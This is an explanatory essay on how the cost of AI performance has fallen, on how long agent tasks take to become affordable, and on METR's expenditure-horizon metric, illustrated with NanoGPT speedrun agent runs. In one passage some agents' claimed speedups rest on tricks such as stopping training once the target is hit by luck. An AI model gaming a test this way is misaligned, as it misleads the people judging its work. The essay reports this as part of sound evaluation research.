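Price cuts on existing models have contributed little to the falling price of a given level of performance. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices and found that a given model's list price fell only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models of equal estimated capability, the price per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of that fall came from new models that were more capable than older ones at similar prices. The price fell in steps, and one small model, GPT-5 nano, accounted for 43% of the largest monthly drop. Zhu found no fall from January to July 2026.

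Small models can catch up through distillation, in which developers train them to imitate a larger model's reasoning. Erol and colleagues found that new small models did most to reduce costs on basic mathematics, but large models did most on questions that require a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models did most on difficult mathematics.

Using fewer tokens can save money even when each token costs more. In an example from Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2 used almost nine times fewer tokens, but the cost fell only about threefold, so each of its tokens must have cost nearly three times as much.

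Token prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between providers. To separate these from better models and software, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Many companies can offer the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Among open models, the cost of reaching a given score on the AIME problems fell 4.7-fold a year. Hardware costs fell about 30% a year, a factor of 1.4, which leaves a factor of about 3.3 as their estimate of annual technical progress. Their estimate for GPQA Diamond is 3.2.

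All models together got cheaper 2.5 times as fast as open models on the AIME problems, but only 1.15 times as fast on GPQA Diamond. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to competition. Investors' subsidies could also explain some of it. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr asked how much prices had fallen because AI companies were selling at a loss. If investors stopped covering those losses, prices might rise, but the threefold technical gain would remain.

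### Why the best models still cost more

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This is compatible with the falling cost of a fixed score, as these invented prices show:

| Score | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| 70% | Not available | $5.00 | $0.50 |
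| 80% | Not available | Not available | $25.00 |

The cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of ten every year. But a buyer who always wants the highest score pays $1, then $5, then $25, because the amount of inference needed for the highest score grows faster than prices fall.

The share of progress that depended on higher spending varied between benchmarks. Among the models with the best score for their price, holding cost fixed cut the rate of improvement by about half on GPQA Diamond, but by less than a fifth on the AIME problems and SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software fixes. On AIME, models limited to a tenth of the budget were only about three months behind.

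These rising costs are compatible with Woodruff's flat cost ratios, because the METR tasks near a model's horizon get longer as models improve, while the questions on these benchmarks don't.

### How long a buyer has to wait

Suppose an agent can do a task but costs *R* times as much as a person, and the cost falls *f*-fold each year. If wages stay the same, the cost ratio after *T* years is *R*/*f*^*T*. The agent reaches parity when this equals 1:

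$$T = \frac{\ln R}{\ln f}$$

At ten times the wage and a 13-fold annual fall, *T* is 2.30/2.56, or 0.9 years. The table gives the wait in months.

| Agent's cost today | 13-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the wage | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 times the wage | 11 | 17 | 25 |
| 100 times the wage | 22 | 34 | 50 |

The 13-fold rate is an average over scores of all ages. A tenfold cost gap would close in a little over six months at the 75-fold rate for a newly reached score, but would take 18 months at the 4.7-fold rate for a two-year-old score.

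With horizons doubling every four months, if a task takes 11 months to become affordable, the best agents can by then do tasks 6.5 times as long, or nearly 80 times as long if it takes 25 months. A modest difference in how fast prices fall therefore greatly changes how far the horizons of affordable agents are below those on the chart.

The lag grows only if new tasks start at ever higher cost ratios. If the starting ratio tripled and prices fell 13-fold every year, each year's new tasks would take about five months longer to become affordable than the previous year's. There is little sign of this so far on METR's tasks, where a typical success is already cheap enough that a buyer doesn't have to wait.

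An agent may not be worth using even when its inference costs no more than the human's wage, because checking its work doesn't automatically get cheaper. In the earlier example of a $240 task with $60 of checking and a 50% success rate, the agent is worth using only if a run costs less than $60. If a run now costs $2,400, ten times the wage, the price has to fall 40-fold. That would take 17 months if prices fall 13-fold a year, or 40 months if they fall 3-fold a year.

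### Does the rate apply to long agent tasks?

Roodman's five benchmarks don't include long agent tasks. Of the three that Gundlach and colleagues used, SWE-bench Verified is the closest to agent work. They estimated from only 13 data points that the cost of a fixed score on it fell 4.7-fold a year. The 90% interval runs from a rise of almost 50% a year to a 32-fold fall, so the cost may not have fallen at all.

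Costs appear to fall faster on shorter coding tasks. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* uses results from two coding benchmarks, WeirdML and Aider Polyglot. Halving every two months is a 64-fold fall each year, but the exact rate depends heavily on how the trend line is fitted. For Aider Polyglot, three ways of fitting it give halving times of 2.4, 1.4 and 1.0 months, or annual falls of about 31-fold, 370-fold and 3,200-fold.

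More recent estimates conflict. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, from August 2026, uses data from the testing company Artificial Analysis and reports that the cost per task at a given level on the company's general index of model ability fell to about a thirtieth of what it had been a year earlier. Zhu also used Artificial Analysis's data but could not establish any decline in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task.

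Zhu's result is weak evidence against a rapid fall. The token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026, which Zhu also applied to earlier months. They covered only 14 of the 87 models that had been the cheapest way to reach some score in Epoch AI's data. Zhu says that the series can't test Epoch AI's finding. Neither CatalystNeuro's figure nor Zhu's is specifically about long agent tasks.

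The cost of long tasks may fall more slowly, because shorter answers save less when most of the cost comes from rereading the transcript. In the earlier 100-step run that cost $7.20, halving what the model writes at each step would save only 19%. Finishing in half as many steps would save 67%, so long tasks could still get cheaper quickly if newer models need fewer steps.

McFadyen and colleagues' data suggest that the number of tokens needed per solution has fallen modestly so far. On TerminalBench, output tokens per solution dropped 33% between models released ten months apart. Combined with Zhu's 40% annual fall in token prices, this gives a cost reduction of about 2.5-fold a year. This estimate is rough and probably too low, because McFadyen and colleagues tested only leading models, while a buyer who needs last year's performance can switch to a smaller model.

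Smaller models may be worse substitutes for larger ones on long tasks than on exams. Epoch AI suspects that below a certain size, a model can't be a good general agent however well its developers distil it. It also says heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of a given benchmark score may fall faster than the price of equally useful work. Training data that contains test questions could have the same effect. When Zhu excluded six benchmarks with signs of this problem, one estimate of the annual fall in token prices dropped from 53% to 30%.

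Cheaper models can come close to the best on some demanding agent work. On *PhysDesignBench*, GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra at a seventh of the cost. That comparison doesn't show how fast the cost of either score is falling, but a buyer who can accept the lower score can save that much now. For a long task that no cheaper model can do, a tenfold drop in cost within 11 months is plausible but optimistic, and about two years is a more cautious estimate.

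## At what budget do people overtake agents?

METR has estimated this budget for only one problem, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that at a budget of about $3,300, people overtook the best agent it tested. Newer models have since replaced the ones METR tested.

### When one horizon isn't enough

A time horizon works well as a single figure when an agent stops improving after spending a small fraction of what a person would be paid for the same task. But there is no natural budget for an agent that is still improving after spending $240 on a task that a person would do for $240. A horizon measured with a $100 limit understates what the agent can do, and raising the limit to $1,000 includes tasks that a person would do for less.

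METR gave this as one reason for proposing another measure in July 2026. Pass-or-fail scoring also loses information on open-ended problems, such as making a program faster, where a slightly better result is nearly always possible. And some of these problems require expensive experiments, which a token budget doesn't cover.

The new measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a problem. To find it, an evaluator plots improvement against total spending for both, including experiments, and looks for the point where the curves cross. Below that budget the agent achieves more for the money, and above it the person does. METR's RE-Bench tests had already shown curves that cross in this way. If $s_A(x)$ and $s_H(x)$ are the improvements that the agent and the person achieve with *x* dollars, then

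$$\text{expenditure horizon} = \text{the largest } x \text{ for which } s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)$$

### Why $2,000 doesn't buy twice as much as $1,000

Running an agent twice usually won't give twice the gain, even if the agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent is like a robot that picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly but can reach the whole tree.

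Let *λ* be the share of apples within the robot's reach, $x_H$ and $x_A$ the spending on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ the rates at which a dollar spent on each finds the remaining apples. The share of apples left is

$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick. The second covers the high apples, which only people can pick, so it doesn't contain $x_A$.

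In the invented example below, the agent can reach 30% of the apples, and it finds those ten times as fast per dollar as a person would.

| Budget | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by a person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $3,430 | 29% | 29% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

With the first $1,000, the agent picks twice as many apples as a person does, but the second $1,000 adds 7 percentage points for the agent and nearly 9 for the person. The expenditure horizon is $3,430.

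In this model, earlier work by people doesn't change an agent's expenditure horizon, because people pick at every height and leave the same proportion of apples within the agent's reach. But earlier work by agents shortens the horizon. After this agent has spent $1,350, only a tenth of the remaining apples are within its reach, and a fresh copy of it has an expenditure horizon of zero.

Cunningham and Shetty infer that each new model should bring a one-off jump in progress on a problem, after which progress returns to the pace set by people. As evidence, they cite cases where agents made real but shallow improvements. In one, an agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days and found about 20 useful ones, which together cut training time by about 11%. Their estimate of what an agent could contribute in early 2026 is very rough, at about a week of professional work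 in one part of the essay and about a month in another.

The model also leaves out people's ability to concentrate on ideas that agents can't find, and the possibility that agents make people faster. The curves could cross even if agents' abilities had no ceiling. If each doubling of spending on an agent brings the same gain, going from $1,000 to $2,000 adds only as much as going from $500 to $1,000, so a person who makes steady progress will eventually catch up.

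### When to stop paying the agent

A buyer who can switch to a person shouldn't wait until the expenditure horizon. The time to switch is when the next dollar would achieve as much with a person as with the agent. In the example that happens at $1,350, when the agent has picked 22% of the apples. A person would have needed about $2,510 to pick as many, so the agent has saved $1,160. METR calls this the cost saving:

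$$\text{cost saving} = \max_x \left\{ s_H^{-1}(s_A(x)) - x \right\}$$

Here $s_H^{-1}(s_A(x))$ is what a person would charge for the improvement that the agent achieved with *x* dollars. The saving falls back to zero at the expenditure horizon.

With $10,000 to spend, the best plan is to spend $1,350 on the agent and the rest on people. Together they pick 67% of the apples, compared with 63% for people alone. The cost saving is a better measure of what an agent is worth to a buyer, but METR finds the expenditure horizon easier to explain and estimate. The two measures are close when an agent makes nearly all of its progress very cheaply and then stops.

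### What people charge for a 1% speedup

METR tested the method on the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants use eight H100 chips to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy in predicting text, and the fastest training program holds the record. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to METR's earlier review of the contest, a training method called Muon that came out of it has since been used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2.

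To estimate how much human work this progress took, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. They had spent about 142 hours on improvements totalling 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind every record from the code and discussions, which gave 10 hours per 1%. On the six records, Opus's estimates were 37% below the contributors' own, so METR scaled the overall figure up to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% improvement cost about $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

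The 95% confidence interval for the scaling factor alone gives a cost range of about $1,600 to $3,900. The true cost is probably above $2,500, because the estimate leaves out most background work. One contributor reported about 500 hours of thinking and discussion over the year. Spread over that person's 18 records, those hours would add about 28 hours to each, more than doubling the 24-hour average for the six records.

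METR drew the human curve as a straight line because the cost of each 1% gain stayed surprisingly steady as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. The same gain cost only about $200 in the contest's early months, when contestants were mostly importing known techniques, so the line applies only to the recent part of the contest.

### Six agent runs

METR ran six models as agents, all starting from record 78, a program from March 2026 that trained the model in 85.56 seconds. Each had up to $10,000 to spend over about five days, including the cost of 32 H100s for experiments.

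Training results vary randomly, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by luck. METR therefore did at least 40 reruns of every solution with claimed progress. The gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving both with an expenditure horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, at $3,300, with a confirmed speedup of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 was second, at $2,300, with a speedup of about 1%.

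At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human work would bring a 4% speedup. Even the best agent saved at most a few thousand dollars of work in a contest that people have put an estimated $250,000 into.

Some of the confirmed gains were also of little use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rest included tricks such as stopping the training as soon as the model happened to reach the target. The accepted part of Opus 4.8's speedup is about 0.9%, which would cost roughly $2,250 in human labour. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs".

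That fits the apple-picking model, though the contest's history supports it less clearly. By April 2026, four of its records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged all four ideas shallow or moderate, but not much different from recent human ideas. One agent found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a fault people had missed for months.

### How much the estimates could change

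In most of the runs, experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost. METR thinks much of this was waste, because the agents had constant access to all 32 chips. The two human contributors mostly worked on one chip at a time, and each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. METR left this out of the human cost, but including it would make little difference. For the contributor with 18 records, computing cost about $170 per record, compared with about $3,600 for labour.

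Cheaper experiments would barely lengthen the expenditure horizon. A person would charge $3,750 for Opus 4.8's full 1.5% speedup, so unless the agent found more improvements, its horizon couldn't exceed $3,750 even if it cost nothing to run. The cost saving would grow much more. At a fifth of the cost, Opus 4.8 would reach a 1.3% speedup for $660 instead of $3,300 and save at least $2,640. Making an agent more efficient can therefore save a lot of money even if its expenditure horizon stays low.

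The horizon is very sensitive to the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR expected the speedup at the crossing point to be more stable than the dollar figure. For Opus 4.8, this holds at the two higher rates, where the speedup is 1.3% and 1.4%. At the lowest rate it is 0.12%, because people overtake the agent almost immediately. The $14,400 figure exceeds the $10,000 limit on a run, so it is presumably based on the assumption that the agent made no further progress.

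The choice of starting point could bias the horizons in either direction. Record 78 already contained some improvements by agents, which probably shortened the horizons. But developers may also have trained their models on this contest, which would have lengthened them, and METR couldn't check. In earlier tests that started from a 2024 record, the models evidently remembered later solutions, so METR discarded those results. None of the models showed knowledge of records after number 78.

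The results are good evidence that these agents, in this set-up, fell behind people well before spending $10,000. They can't show how agents compare with people in AI research generally, because they cover only one problem, with one run per model.

### Newer models went further

METR's test did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out. The AI company Prime Intellect has since tested all three on a related contest. That contest counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimizer (the method that updates the model's parameters) and related settings.

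An earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), had agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 make about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. But the agents needed new human records to keep improving. When the researchers required original ideas, the agents couldn't improve on the baseline.

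In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. The table uses step counts from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* to show how much of that gap some of the models closed.

| Model | After 24 hours | At the end | Length of run |
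|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 doubled its progress after the first day without any new human records to build on. Differences of a few points between models mean little, because two runs of the same model in the same scaffold typically ended the first day about 54 steps apart, or 8% of the gap. The final figures somewhat overstate typical performance, since Prime Intellect usually continued only the best of at least three runs.

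These results don't contradict METR's low horizons. Opus 4.8 cut the number of steps by 8%, far more than its 1.5% speedup in METR's test, but it started from a much less optimised program, which left many more easy improvements (the "low apples" in the apple-picking model). Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new methods in any run, and the successful ideas resembled published ones.

Fable 5's result suggests that the newest models can make use of much larger budgets than the ones METR tested. It doesn't provide an expenditure horizon, because nobody has estimated what people spent to reach 2,600 steps, so there is no human curve for Fable 5's to cross.

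### People working with agents

In practice, researchers use agents as assistants, and the two together may do better than either alone. Testing this would require a third curve, for people assisted by agents, which METR has not measured for NanoGPT. METR can't assume that assistance helps, because one of its earlier studies found that people were less productive with AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a first step. In this November pilot, participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which is good evidence that the newer model made people faster than the older one did. But no group worked without AI, so the pilot can't show at what budget an assisted person beats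 a person working alone.

### When each measure fails

METR's review of capability metrics compares the expenditure horizon with other measures of ability. Each measure loses information by reducing a curve to a single number.

| Measure | What it gives | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | The result for a set budget | Agents keep improving beyond that budget |
| Score at the plateau | The best result at any reasonable cost | Agents never reach a plateau |
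| Spending at a fixed score | The cost of a set result | The agent can't achieve that result |
| Returns to spending | The gain from, say, doubling the budget | Gains follow no regular pattern |
| Expenditure horizon | The budget at which people catch up | People never catch up, or the curves are nearly parallel |
| Cost saving | The most an agent can save | The saving grows without limit |
| Relative cost | A person's cost divided by the agent's for the same result | The ratio varies with the result chosen |

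Score at fixed spending is the most common measure, and it is adequate when agents level off at low spending. In the apple-picking example, though, the agent looks twice as good as a person at $1,000 and half as good at $10,000. Measuring the returns to spending would show this change, but not whether the agent started ahead.

The measures that compare agents with people face a bigger problem if agents become better at every budget. Suppose a 1% speedup always costs $500 with an agent and $2,500 with a person. The curves never cross, so there is no finite expenditure horizon, and the cost saving grows with spending. Relative cost still works, because the agent is five times cheaper for any speedup. Relative cost is the inverse of the cost ratio, except that it compares the cost of reaching the same score.

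METR suggests that evaluators could then report an agent's returns directly, as it now does for people, in terms such as $500 per 1% speedup. This would also work for results that no person has achieved, where relative cost can't be calculated because there is no human cost to compare against.
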